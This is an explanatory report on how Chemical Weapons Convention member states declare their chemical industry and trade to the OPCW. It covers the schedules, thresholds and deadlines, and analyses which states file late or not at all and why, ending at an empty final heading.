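# Late, incomplete and missing industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

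## What states must declare about their chemical industry, and when

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals used in these weapons are also used in plastics, inks and detergents, and the Convention allows its members to make and trade them for peaceful purposes. In return, each member, known as a state party, must submit reports called declarations on the relevant parts of its chemical industry by fixed dates and admit inspectors to some of the plants. Declarations on peaceful industry and trade fall under Article VI, and officials call them Article VI declarations, while Article III covers declarations of chemical weapons and the facilities that made them.

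The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Convention from The Hague. Its members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, and between those meetings an Executive Council of 41 states oversees compliance. The permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat ("the Secretariat"), receives the declarations, analyses them and sends inspectors.

Companies send their figures to a National Authority rather than directly to the OPCW in The Hague. Article VII of the Convention requires each state party to set up or designate this government office, which also deals with the OPCW and with other members. The British one is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office deals with about 350 organisations a year, runs an online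 database for their returns and forwards the national declarations through the OPCW's secure exchange system. An Act of Parliament requires companies, universities and individuals to give the office the information it asks for.

Article VI requires each state to submit an initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for that state (paragraph 7) and "annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities" after that (paragraph 8). The Verification Annex, which has a separate part for each class of chemical, specifies which chemicals and facilities must be declared, in what quantities and by what dates. In practice, National Authorities work from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide that combines the Annex's rules with the members' later decisions on how to apply them.

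### The three schedules and the other plants

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, ordered by the risk they pose and the extent of their peaceful use. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes each schedule with examples. Schedule 1 holds chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and that have very few peaceful uses. Programmes that monitor shellfish for paralytic poison, for example, use the toxin saxitoxin as a calibration standard. No state may possess more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 holds precursors, and some agents, that have moderate commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient of water-based inks. Schedule 3 holds chemicals in wide industrial use, such as triethanolamine, which is a precursor of nitrogen mustard and a common ingredient of shampoo.

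States must also declare plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. The Convention calls these plants "other chemical production facilities" and their products "discrete organic chemicals", which means nearly every identifiable carbon compound except carbon's oxides and sulfides and metal carbonates. Polymers are excluded but the monomers used to make them are not, so a state may have to declare a plastics plant that produces its own monomer on site. States have declared thousands of these facilities.

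A state declares its industry by plant site, meaning one or more plants under a single operational control, together with their shared offices, laboratories and stores. The treaty defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction, processing as a physical step, such as purification or formulation, that leaves the chemical unchanged, and consumption as converting it into another chemical. A pesticide firm that buys active ingredients and blends them for sale therefore does not produce chemicals in the treaty's sense, although states have declared some such firms by mistake.

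The Verification Annex sets these quantities for plants:

| Class | Activity that counts | A state must declare the site if the quantity is | Period considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount at the state's "single small-scale facility" or for protective purposes elsewhere; 100 g or more a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Past year and coming year |
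| Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 kg of a part A chemical with an asterisk; more than 100 kg of any other part A chemical; more than 1 tonne of a part B chemical | Any of the past three years, or the coming year |
| Schedule 3 | Production | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | Past year or coming year |
| Other chemical production facilities | Production by synthesis | More than 200 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals across the site, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine in one or more of its plants | Past year |

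Protective purposes include testing gas masks and chemical alarms. Schedule 2 is divided into Parts A and B. A site that stops handling a Schedule 2 chemical must still be declared for some time after the last batch because of the three-year period.

Dilute mixtures are largely exempt. A state need not declare a mixture that contains 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a Schedule 2 part B chemical. For Schedule 2 part A chemicals the limit is 1 per cent, with a partial exemption up to 10 per cent for small annual amounts. Above the limit, only the weight of the chemical itself counts, so 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 per cent triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. Unlisted organic chemicals have no such exemption, but sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are outside the rules.

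States must declare less detail about facilities that pose less risk. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000), a paper by Tanzman and Kellman for an OPCW seminar in Beijing, describes what each type of declaration includes. A Schedule 1 declaration includes a technical description of the facility, and a Schedule 2 declaration gives quantities for each plant site. For the other chemical production facilities, the state supplies little more than a list of names, locations and main activities, with output in broad ranges.

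### The filing calendar

| Declaration | Deadline | Most recent date |
|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | 30 days after the Convention enters into force for the state | Differs by state |
| Annual declaration on past activities (all classes, with national totals) | 90 days after the end of the year it covers | 31 March 2026, for 2025 |
| Annual declaration on anticipated activities, Schedule 1 facilities | 90 days before the year it covers | 2 October 2025, for 2026 |
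| Annual declaration on anticipated activities, Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites | 60 days before the year it covers | 1 November 2025, for 2026 |

The dates in the last column come from *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), a note by the OPCW Secretariat that lists which states have filed. States must update their list of other chemical production facilities every year but don't have to file a forecast for them.

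Declarations of past activities are due by the ninetieth day after the end of the year. This is normally 31 March, but in leap years it is 30 March because February has an extra day. Declarations for 2023 were therefore due on 30 March 2024, and a state that filed on 31 March was a day late. Declarations for 2027 will be due on 30 March 2028. The two autumn deadlines do not change in leap years, because they are counted back from 1 January and February does not fall in between.

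Some duties arise during the year. If a company decides in May to start making a Schedule 3 chemical in an amount above the threshold, and the state had not forecast this, the state must declare the change at least five days before production begins. According to the OPCW's handbook, many of these notices do not arrive in time, and the Secretariat often learns of the activity only from the next declaration on past activities or from an inspection. Schedule 1 chemicals require longer notice. A state must give 180 days' notice before a new facility starts work, and both the sending and receiving states must give 30 days' notice before almost any transfer between them.

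### States without plants

A country with no declarable factory may still have to make a yearly declaration, because Article VI also covers trade. Each state party must report aggregate national data, meaning its totals for the previous year. Part VII of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires the quantities of each Schedule 2 chemical that the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the state reports the quantities produced, imported and exported.

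The reporting thresholds for this trade are the same as those for plants, but they apply to the national total. If ten importers each bring in four tonnes of triethanolamine, the national total is 40 tonnes, which is above the 30-tonne threshold. Once the total exceeds the threshold, the state must also name each trading partner. If the amount for one partner is below 30 tonnes, the state may write "<30 tonnes" instead of the exact figure.

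Some countries have to declare only national totals each year. In the Secretariat's list of declarations on 2024, a dozen states, including Bolivia, Mauritius, Panama, Seychelles and Sri Lanka, have an entry only under national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. They declared no plant sites, so the figures probably come from trade. Even in a country with a large chemical industry, more organisations can be involved in reporting for the national totals than in declaring plants. In 2025 the British authority received returns from 66 organisations making discrete organic chemicals, nine with Schedule 2 plant sites and none with Schedule 3 plant sites, while 253 supplied data for the national totals. Britain sets no minimum quantity for national-totals returns, so more organisations report than the treaty alone would require.

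A state with neither plants nor trade above the thresholds must still make the initial declaration, for which the OPCW accepts a checklist with every box ticked "No". After that, as Tanzman and Kellman noted, a country without chemical weapons or a chemical industry may never have to declare anything again. Some states still send a yearly notice that they have nothing to report, called a nil declaration, as Armenia, Liechtenstein and Namibia did for 2025. In a January 2025 status report, the OPCW (2025) pointed out that such notices are "not a requirement of the Convention". A state may also enter a nil for one class within a fuller declaration, as Britain did for its Schedule 3 plant sites in March 2025.

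Because the notice is voluntary, its absence is hard to interpret. A small importing country that sends nothing may have traded below the thresholds, or its officials may have failed to count the trade. Similarly, when a Schedule 2 or 3 site drops out of a state's declaration, the Secretariat cannot tell whether output fell below the threshold or someone forgot the form. The handbook strongly recommends that states at least list the sites concerned. For other chemical production facilities, the Secretariat by default keeps a site with no new form on record with its old details, unless the state has replaced its whole list or asked for a removal. This risks sending inspectors to a plant that has closed.

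### What the declarations are for

The Secretariat chooses plants for inspection from the declared sites, but not every declared site is eligible. For Schedule 2, the inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). For Schedule 3, the inspection threshold is 200 tonnes, and the Secretariat picks at random among the sites above it, under Part VIII of the Annex as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. A factory that makes 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical therefore appears in the declaration but is not routinely inspected for it. Inspectors compare what they find on site with what the state reported. Forecasts in Schedule 2 declarations help with timing inspections because they indicate, preferably to within three months, when the plant expects to handle the chemical.

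The Secretariat also checks declarations by comparing states' trade figures. If one state reports exporting 500 tonnes of a chemical to another, the second state's declaration should show a matching import. When the figures disagree, the Secretariat writes to both governments. Tanzman and Kellman argued that this check works only if most declarations are punctual and accurate, because otherwise evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" of routine failures. They based their argument on the design of the system and hypothetical examples, and gave no figures on how often declarations went wrong.

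### Late, missing and incomplete

A declaration is late if it reaches the Secretariat after its deadline. Belgium's declaration for 2024 arrived on 1 April 2025, one day late.

A declaration is missing if it was due and has not arrived, so the number missing depends on the day of the count. Kuwait's declaration covering 2024 counted as missing until it arrived on 30 March 2026, and after that it counted as 364 days late. A state that has sent nothing is missing a declaration only if it had something to declare.

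A declaration is incomplete if it leaves out something declarable, such as a plant or a year's imports from one country, even if it arrived on time. The handbook describes Schedule 2 and 3 sites that were discovered only after years of operation. The state then declared the latest year but not the earlier ones, and in some cases the gap emerged only during the inspectors' first visit. The state should then amend its earlier declarations, including national totals, as far back as the records allow.

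A state can file one part of its declaration on time and another part late or incomplete. In its figures on anticipated activities for 2025, the OPCW counted states as on time if they met the deadline with "at least part of their declaration", so a government that filed for its Schedule 2 plants in October and its Schedule 3 plants in December would count as on time.

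## How many states declare late or not at all

About 90 states a year now declare chemical plants or trade under Article VI, and just under 70 of them meet the deadline for past activities. Most of the others file within four months. It is harder to tell how many states should have filed but never did, because a state with nothing to declare does not have to file.

The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, reports the figures to the Executive Council twice a year. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2024), issued that January, covers the declarations due in 2023. The January 2025 edition covers those due in 2024, and the June 2025 edition covers the first five months of 2025. The Council noted a further edition, covering all of 2025, in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).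 The Secretariat also issues lists of the states that have filed, with the date each part of a declaration arrived.

### Initial declarations

Each state must file an initial declaration only once, so the backlog has shrunk as the Convention has aged. In 2013, 180 of the 188 states parties had filed theirs. By 2015, only two small Pacific island states, Kiribati and Tonga, had not.

At the end of 2023 Tonga was the only state that had not filed an initial declaration, and the OPCW still had not received one by 31 May 2025. Tonga is also absent from the Secretariat's list of states that sent an annual or nil declaration for 2024, and from its list of those that met the deadline for 2025. Neither list covers initial declarations, so they do not show whether Tonga has filed one since May 2025. Tonga may have nothing to report, but without the checklist of "No" answers the Secretariat has no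 formal statement saying so.

### Late filers since 1997

The Secretariat counts the states that file their annual declaration on past activities after the deadline. The years below are when the activities took place, so the 20 late filers for 2023 missed the deadline of 30 March 2024. The figures come from the OPCW's January 2025 edition.

| Year | Late filers | Year | Late filers | Year | Late filers |
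|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 | 2006 | 34 | 2015 | 14 |
| 1998 | 20 | 2007 | 47 | 2016 | 16 |
| 1999 | 32 | 2008 | 34 | 2017 | 16 |
| 2000 | 31 | 2009 | 44 | 2018 | 8 |
| 2001 | 36 | 2010 | 38 | 2019 | 28 |
| 2002 | 30 | 2011 | 38 | 2020 | 22 |
| 2003 | 48 | 2012 | 39 | 2021 | 15 |
| 2004 | 42 | 2013 | 22 | 2022 | 17 |
| 2005 | 26 | 2014 | 17 | 2023 | 20 |

These counts leave out nil declarations and stop at 31 December of the year the declaration was due. The January 2024 and January 2025 editions give the same figures for every year up to 2022, because a declaration that arrives after the cut-off does not change the figure. The series therefore misses the longest delays, such as that of Kuwait, whose declaration for 2024 arrived in March 2026.

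An average of 39 states filed late each year from 2003 to 2012, compared with 18 from 2013 to 2023. Most of the fall came in two filing rounds, when the number of late filers dropped from 39 for 2012 to 22 for 2013 and 17 for 2014. The Council had adopted a decision on timely submission in November 2007, but 47 states were late with the next declarations, and the number stayed at 34 or more for another five years.

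The count rose from its lowest level, eight for 2018, to 28 for 2019. Declarations for 2019 were due at the end of March 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The OPCW noted in January 2024 that punctuality had improved since then.

The earlier deadline in leap years, 30 March, does not consistently coincide with the peaks. It applied to the declarations on 2003, 2007 and 2019, which include the two highest totals and the sharpest rise, but also to those on 2011 and 2015, when the counts did not rise. It explains none of the 20 late declarations for 2023. The Secretariat's list gives exact dates for that year, and the only submission that arrived on 31 March 2024 was a nil declaration from the Maldives, which the count of late filers excludes.

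### How the date of the count changes the rate

The OPCW calculates its on-time rate by dividing the number of states that met the deadline by the number that have filed so far. This leaves out states that have not filed. When one of them files after the deadline, the rate falls, even though the Secretariat then has more information.

Sixty-nine states with declarable activities had filed their declarations for 2024 by the deadline of 31 March 2025. Fourteen more filed by 31 May, and the OPCW reported an on-time rate of 83 per cent (69 of 83). Another seven filed over the following ten months, which raised the total to 90 in the OPCW's list of 31 March 2026 and lowered the on-time rate to 77 per cent (69 of 90).

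Comparing reports from different months can suggest a trend where there is none, because the rate for a given year falls as late declarations arrive. In January 2025 the OPCW gave a rate of 77 per cent for 2023, and five months later it gave 83 per cent for 2024. But at the end of May 2024, when only 15 of the 20 late filers for 2023 had filed, the rate for 2023 was 82 per cent. Measured at the same point in the cycle, the two years differ by one state.

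The next table uses the Secretariat's 31 December cut-off for every year. The 2021 row combines the total of 82 filers with the 15 late ones, and the 2024 row leaves out Kuwait, which had not filed by the end of 2025.

| Year of activity | On time | Late | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 15 | 82% |
| 2022 | 68 | 17 | 80% |
| 2023 | 68 | 20 | 77% |
| 2024 | 69 | 20 | 78% |

The number of states that file on time has hardly changed. The on-time rate fell after 2021 because more states filed late, and some of them might otherwise have filed nothing. The rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of how well states are meeting their obligations. For example, it would be lower if five states filed late than if they filed nothing.

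### What counts as on time

The Secretariat's lists divide a declaration into up to seven parts, from Schedule 1 facilities to the update on other chemical production facilities. The whole declaration counts as on time if at least one part arrives on time.

South Korea benefited from this rule in 2023. It declared its Schedule 1 facility on 14 March, within the deadline, and sent the rest, including its Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites and all its national totals, on 11 April. The Secretariat counted it among the 68 states that declared on time. If it had counted South Korea as late, the rate for 2022 would have been 79 per cent instead of 80.

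This generous rule has made little difference to the recent rates for past activities, because South Korea is the only state in the lists for 2022, 2023 and 2024 that was on time with one part and late with another. The OPCW also applies the rule to forecasts. It counted Finland and Iran among the 39 of 41 states that were on time with at least part of their forecasts, although Finland sent its Schedule 1 forecast for 2025 one day late and Iran sent its nine days late.

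A declaration filed on time may still be incomplete. Uzbekistan's declaration of its activities in 2024 is dated 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the year ended, and the Secretariat counts it as punctual. Uzbekistan sent a late forecast for 2025 on the same day. The declaration for 2024 has an entry for a Schedule 3 plant site but none for Schedule 3 national totals, although a plant's output normally counts towards the national total. The entry may reflect a clerical error or an early estimate, but the list includes no explanation.

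### Who filed late for 2024

The OPCW's March 2026 list gives dates for each part of every declaration for 2024, so the 21 states that filed late can be compared with the 69 that filed on time. In the table, "scheduled plants" means any non-nil entry for a Schedule 1 facility or a Schedule 2 or 3 plant site.

| What the state declared | On time | Late | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled plants, with or without anything else | 41 | 6 | 87% |
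| Other chemical production facilities but no scheduled plants | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| National totals alone | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| All states with declarable activities | 69 | 21 | 77% |

States with scheduled plants were more punctual than the rest. Of the 21 late filers, 15 had no such plants, and six of those 15 declared only national totals: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. Since these six had no scheduled plants, they were almost certainly reporting trade. Eight other states in the same position filed on time, including Bolivia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

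The last group is so small that a single state changes its rate by seven percentage points. The classification is also uncertain for some states. Kuwait has an entry for a Schedule 2 plant site for 2024, but it had none for 2022 or 2023 and has not forecast any such activity for 2026. If that entry is a mistake, 16 of the late filers had no scheduled plants. The June 2025 edition lists Ecuador's declaration as trade totals dated 30 May, while the later list shows trade totals and other chemical production facilities dated 29 May. Neither correction would change the overall pattern.

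The states that had only national totals to declare also took longer to file after missing the deadline. Nigeria was the quickest of these six, at 35 days, and Turkmenistan the slowest, at 233. Four of the six late filers with scheduled plants (Belgium, Ireland, Singapore and Denmark) filed within 16 days. A likely reason is that a National Authority knows its few large plants but has to find importers through customs records or company surveys.

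The median delay for all 21 states was 35 days. Ten filed within 30 days after the deadline, and five of those were no more than four days late. Serbia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Turkmenistan and Kuwait each filed more than 100 days late, with Kuwait last at 364 days.

Belgium and Kuwait each count as one late filer, but their delays had very different effects. Belgium declared plants under all three schedules but was only one day late, so the delay barely affected when the Secretariat could use the data. Kuwait's declaration was missing for a year, and during that time the Secretariat had no Kuwaiti import figures for 2024 to compare with the sales to Kuwait that other states reported.

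The count also gives every state equal weight, whatever the size of its industry. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States filed on time for each year from 2022 to 2025. The 23 per cent of filers that were late for 2024 therefore probably account for much less than 23 per cent of the world's chemical production, although the OPCW does not publish the figures needed to calculate their share.

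### States that are late every year

The lists for 2022, 2023 and 2024 contain 58 late declarations from 32 states. Eight states were late in all three years and account for 24 of the 58.

| State | Days late for 2022 | Days late for 2023 | Days late for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Indonesia | 12 | 164 | 123 |
| Ireland | 39 | 32 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 97 | 75 | 364 |
| Myanmar | 11 | 41 | 114 |
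| Serbia | 60 | 153 | 113 |
| Singapore | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Viet Nam | 6 | 17 | 29 |

States with scheduled plants and states without them are both among those repeatedly late. Denmark, Ireland, Serbia and Singapore have such plants, and all but Serbia are wealthy countries with well-staffed governments. Ireland and Singapore have cut their delays to a few days, while Myanmar's and Viet Nam's have grown each year. Kazakhstan and Malta were late for 2022 and 2023 and had sent nothing for 2024 by the end of March 2026, so in practice they also count as repeatedly late.

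Other states file late only in some years. Belgium was six days late for 2022, on time for 2023, one day late for 2024 and on time for 2025. Bahrain filed almost three weeks early for 2023 and two months late for 2024. Nigeria and Turkmenistan do not appear in the lists for 2022 and 2023, so their late declarations for 2024 gave the Secretariat more information than it had received from them for either of those years.

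### The declarations for 2025

By the 31 March 2026 deadline, 66 states with declarable activities had filed for 2025, and six more had sent nil declarations. The OPCW described these figures as comparable with the previous year's 69 and seven. Of the 69 states that filed on time for 2024, 59 did so again for 2025. The other seven of the 66, including Belgium, Kuwait, Oman and Tunisia, had all been late the previous year. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 only one day before the deadline for 2025, which it also met.

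Ten states that had been on time for 2024 were missing from the list: Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Georgia, Iran, Libya, Panama, Seychelles, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Some may have had nothing to declare, but this is unlikely for Iran, which declared scheduled plants for 2024 and sent forecasts for all three schedules in the autumn of 2025. Fourteen of the 21 late filers for 2024 had also not filed for 2025, including seven of the eight states that had been late three years in a row. Only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had told the Secretariat that they expected difficulties.

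Twenty-four of the 90 states that declared activities for 2024 had sent nothing for 2025 when the deadline passed. If all of them file eventually and no other state does, the on-time rate for 2025 will be 73 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for 2024 on the same basis.

### Why forecasts are more punctual

States are more often on time with their annual declarations on anticipated activities, which are due in the autumn. The figures exclude nil declarations.

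| Year covered by the forecast | Schedule 1 facilities | Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 of 24 on time (96%) | 36 of 38 on time (95%) |
| 2025 | 21 of 23 on time (91%) | 37 of 39 on time (95%) |
| 2026 | 21 of 24 on time (88%) | 35 of 37 on time (95%) |

Only states with scheduled plants have to send forecasts, and these states are also more punctual in declaring past activities. This may help explain why forecasts arrive on time more often. Forecasts may also be easier to prepare, because they cover only plants and require no trade figures.

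Comparing the same states' records on both kinds of declaration helps to separate the two explanations. Of the 37 states that forecast Schedule 2 or 3 activity for 2026, 95 per cent did so on time, and 34, or 92 per cent, were on time with their declarations of past activities for 2024. Of the 24 states with Schedule 1 forecasts, 88 per cent were on time with the forecasts and the same share with past activities. Together the two groups contain 40 states, of which 36, or 90 per cent, declared their 2024 activities on time. Among the other 50 states that declared activities for that year, 33 were on time, or 66 per cent. The make-up of the group that submits forecasts therefore explains nearly all of the difference, at least in this round.

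The rates for forecasts, like those for past activities, leave out states that should have declared but did not. Georgia, Ireland, Kuwait, Portugal, Ukraine and Uzbekistan declared Schedule 2 or 3 plant sites for 2024 but had sent neither a forecast nor a nil declaration for 2026 by 31 March 2026. This is not necessarily a breach, since a plant may expect to stay below the threshold, and the three-year rule keeps idle Schedule 2 sites in the declarations on past activities. But Georgia, Ireland and Uzbekistan had sent forecasts for 2025. If all six states owed forecasts for 2026, the on-time rate for Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts would be 81 per cent instead of 95.

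### States that send nothing

By the end of March 2026, 101 of the Convention's 193 members had sent the Secretariat a declaration for 2024. Of these, 90 declared activities and 11 submitted nil declarations. The other 92 had sent nothing, but not all of them have missing declarations, because many small countries have nothing to declare and need not say so. The OPCW does not publish an estimate of how many of the 92 were required to submit a declaration.

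The most useful evidence comes from states that declared activities one year and then stopped. The Secretariat writes to these states each year to ask whether the activities are still declarable. It contacted nine in the round for 2022 and eight in each of the next two rounds.

States that have not filed a declaration in the first months often file one later. At the end of May 2025, nine states that had declared activities for 2023 had no entry for 2024. Six of them (Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Indonesia, Kuwait, Myanmar and Serbia) filed over the next ten months, and all six declared activities.

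Kazakhstan, Malta and Syria had still not filed declarations for 2024 by the end of March 2026. Kazakhstan is the most likely to owe one. It had declared a Schedule 3 plant site and other chemical production facilities for both 2022 and 2023, and would owe nothing for 2024 only if it had lost or scaled down all of them. Malta and Syria had declared only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals for 2023, so a modest drop in imports could have taken them below the 30-tonne threshold. If all three file, the on-time rate for 2024 will fall again, to 74 per cent.

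In the lists for 2022, 2023 and 2024, 94 states declared activities at least once, and 80 of them did so every year. Of the other 14, Burkina Faso and Tunisia sent nil declarations for the years when they had no activities, and 12 had no entry for at least one year. The Philippines, for example, declared trade totals for 2022 and 2024 but had sent nothing for 2023 by the end of 2024. Uzbekistan also has no entry for 2023, but it declared a Schedule 3 plant site for both 2022 and 2024, so it is more likely to have omitted a declaration than to have had no activity that year.

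These 12 states are the best candidates for missing declarations, because each is known to have had something to declare in a neighbouring year or the one after. The method would miss a state that has imported scheduled chemicals above the threshold for years and never reported them. It would be among the 99 members that declared no activities in any of the three years, and the filing lists alone would not distinguish it from a country with no declarable trade.

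## Why some governments cannot collect the data from their companies

Governments seldom know how much of a chemical their factories make unless the companies report it. To file a declaration, a National Authority needs the legal power to demand the figures, a list of firms to ask, forms with a deadline, a way to check the answers, rules that protect trade secrets and a secure way to send the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW Secretariat's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2015) groups the reasons late filers gave into five categories: passing the necessary law, identifying what is declarable, collecting the data, preparing the declaration and sending it.

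### The power to demand figures

Article VII requires every member to put the treaty's prohibitions into its own law, to punish violations, including those its nationals commit abroad, and to report these steps to the OPCW. In 2013 the members agreed on a checklist of "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor declarable plants. It covers definitions, control of the listed chemicals and reporting of their import and export, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a legal basis for detailed regulations, and a National Authority. A state with declarable plants also needs rules requiring operators to report their production and admit inspectors.

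The table counts a state as having full laws if its laws cover all the initial measures. The figures for 2013, 2024 and 2025 come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| Year | Full laws | Partial laws or none |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 82 |
| 2021 | 118 | 75 |
| 2024 | 128 | 65 |
| 2025 | 130 | 63 |

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) lists 74 states without full laws as of July 2021. The table has 75 because the OPCW also counts the State of Palestine, which the United States does not recognise as a member.

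Of the 63 states without full laws in July 2025, 36 had partial laws. The other 27 either had none or had not reported any to the Secretariat. All 23 members in Eastern Europe had full laws, compared with 25 of the 52 in Africa. Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea have been members since the Convention took effect in 1997 but still had no implementing law on record.

More states have banned chemical weapons than have required companies to report. According to the OPCW, 153 states have fully enacted the treaty's main prohibitions, while 134 have full reporting rules for imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals and 118 have them for other chemical production facilities. Part of this gap is harmless, since a country without plants doesn't need rules for them. But some states with declarable plants have yet to report any of these additional measures. Their governments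 may have no means of making a company submit its data, even though they can prosecute someone for making nerve agent.

In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the government this power and also obliges companies to let OPCW inspectors in. Producing, possessing or using a Schedule 1 chemical requires a licence, with limited exemptions. In 2025, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued individual licences for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes to 11 organisations, two of which are allowed to produce the chemicals. Licence holders must report their production and use every year, so the authority knows before the year begins whom to ask for data on Schedule 1 chemicals.

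The United States joined without a law requiring companies to report this data. It ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect, so its initial declaration was due on 29 May 1997. Congress passed the implementing act almost 17 months later, on 21 October 1998, the date from which the act's section *Annual report on inspections* counts the President's first deadline for reporting to Congress. Companies then needed regulations telling them what to report, and the government did not submit its industry declarations until 2000, about three years late.

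The delay was partly due to the lack of a law giving officials the right to ask companies for figures. Once the act passed, the declarations still took more than a year, because officials had to write the questions and find the companies. Poverty and inexperience cannot explain the delay, since the country had a large chemical industry and a well-funded civil service.

A National Authority without legal powers has to rely on what firms volunteer and what other departments already hold. It may send no declaration, or it may send one that gives trade totals from customs records but leaves out the plants. On the Secretariat's list, a declaration that leaves out the plants looks the same as one from a country that has none.

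### Finding the firms

Even in Britain, changes in industry may not fully explain the rise and fall in the number of returns. The number of organisations reporting on unlisted organic chemicals rose from 132 in 1997 to 153 in 1998, and has since fallen to 66. A rise would be expected while officials were still finding firms, although the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does not give a reason for it.

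Returns for the national totals, which cover trade as well as small-scale production and use, have been more erratic. They fell from 285 in 2006 to 193 in 2010 and were back up to 289 in 2012. The financial crisis may account for some of the fall, but a third of the organisations are unlikely to have stopped handling these chemicals and then started again. It is at least as plausible that the authority changed whom it asked or how it counted them.

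Firms also have to realise that the rules apply to them. A detergent manufacturer may not know that it handles a precursor of nitrogen mustard. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a handbook to help companies work out whether they must declare a chemical. In a country without such outreach, officials have to find each firm themselves, through business registers, customs records or personal knowledge.

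If a firm is missing from the list, the declaration can arrive on time but will be incomplete. Myanmar may be an example. The U.S. State Department reported in 2022 that the country had failed to declare three urea fertiliser plants and a methanol plant, all under its Ministry of Energy. Since the state owned the plants, the government hardly needed a special law to learn their output. A more likely obstacle is that one ministry did not tell another. However, the department concluded only that the plants "probably" have enough capacity to be declarable, whereas the treaty's threshold depends on how much a plant actually makes.

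### Forms, deadlines and checks

In the 90 days after the end of the year, companies have to close their books and complete the forms, and the National Authority has to chase late replies, add up the national totals and submit the declaration. Companies therefore have less than 90 days to report. Britain submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, so its companies must have had even less time.

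The British report for 2025 contains no figures on late or missing company returns, and does not record how many firms needed a reminder or whether anyone faced a penalty. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero states that all the UK's declarations met the international deadlines and "the UK's reporting obligations". This is good evidence that the declarations were on time, but it doesn't establish that every company replied. An authority can meet the deadline by leaving out a firm that has not answered, or by using last year's figure for it, and the Secretariat would see only that the declaration arrived on time.

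When returns arrive at different times, a government can wait for the last one or send its declaration in parts. According to the OPCW, Argentina declared its plants for 2014 on 30 March 2015, one day before the deadline, and its national totals on 4 April. Slovakia sent most of its declaration for the same year on 2 March but did not declare its Schedule 1 facility until 22 April. Both governments would have counted as late if they had waited for their last figures before sending anything.

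Officials must then check what the companies send. A plant that reported 300 tonnes last year and nothing this year may have closed, or its manager may have forgotten the form, and only someone with last year's return will notice the change. Errors that officials miss can also take up the company's time later. Tanzman and Kellman pointed out that inspectors who find inconsistencies during a visit may ask for clarification, and that resolving them might require access to other parts of the plant.

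Many governments do not keep good enough records to collect the data. In 2025 some states described their legislation to the Secretariat as less complete than they had in earlier years, which the OPCW attributed partly to poor systems for keeping institutional knowledge. Others told the Secretariat that they had no comprehensive overview of their national laws on the Convention. The ministries responsible may not tell the National Authority about changes. These findings concern laws, but the same offices prepare the declarations, and an office that has lost track of its country's laws probably also has trouble keeping records on several hundred companies.

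### Trade secrets and transmission

Production volumes and customers' names are valuable to competitors, so a company has reason to withhold them unless the law keeps them confidential. According to the OPCW, 127 states had reported full rules on confidentiality by July 2025, compared with 94 in 2013. If companies refused to supply figures for this reason, a declaration would omit a plant or be late. There is little evidence of how often this happens. The Secretariat has recorded five reasons for lateness, and objections from industry are not among them, although "difficulties with collecting data" could include them.

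States have to send the finished declaration to The Hague securely. Since July 2014 the Secretariat has offered an encrypted online system, the Secure Information Exchange. Only 15 of the 79 states that met the deadline in March 2015 used it.

States that explain their delays most often cite difficulty sending the declaration. Thirteen states were late with their declarations for 2014, and four of them gave the OPCW a reason. Algeria (seven days late), Morocco (two days) and Pakistan (one day) cited logistical difficulties in transmission, while Bolivia (29 days) cited difficulties in collecting data. Morocco also asked for help preparing its declarations, which suggests that its problems began before the document was ready to send.

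The other nine states gave no reason, and five of them were more than two weeks late. The explanations on record therefore come mostly from states with small problems. None of the four states that gave a reason mentioned legislation, but it could still be a reason for the countries that did not reply.

### Filing without a law or an office

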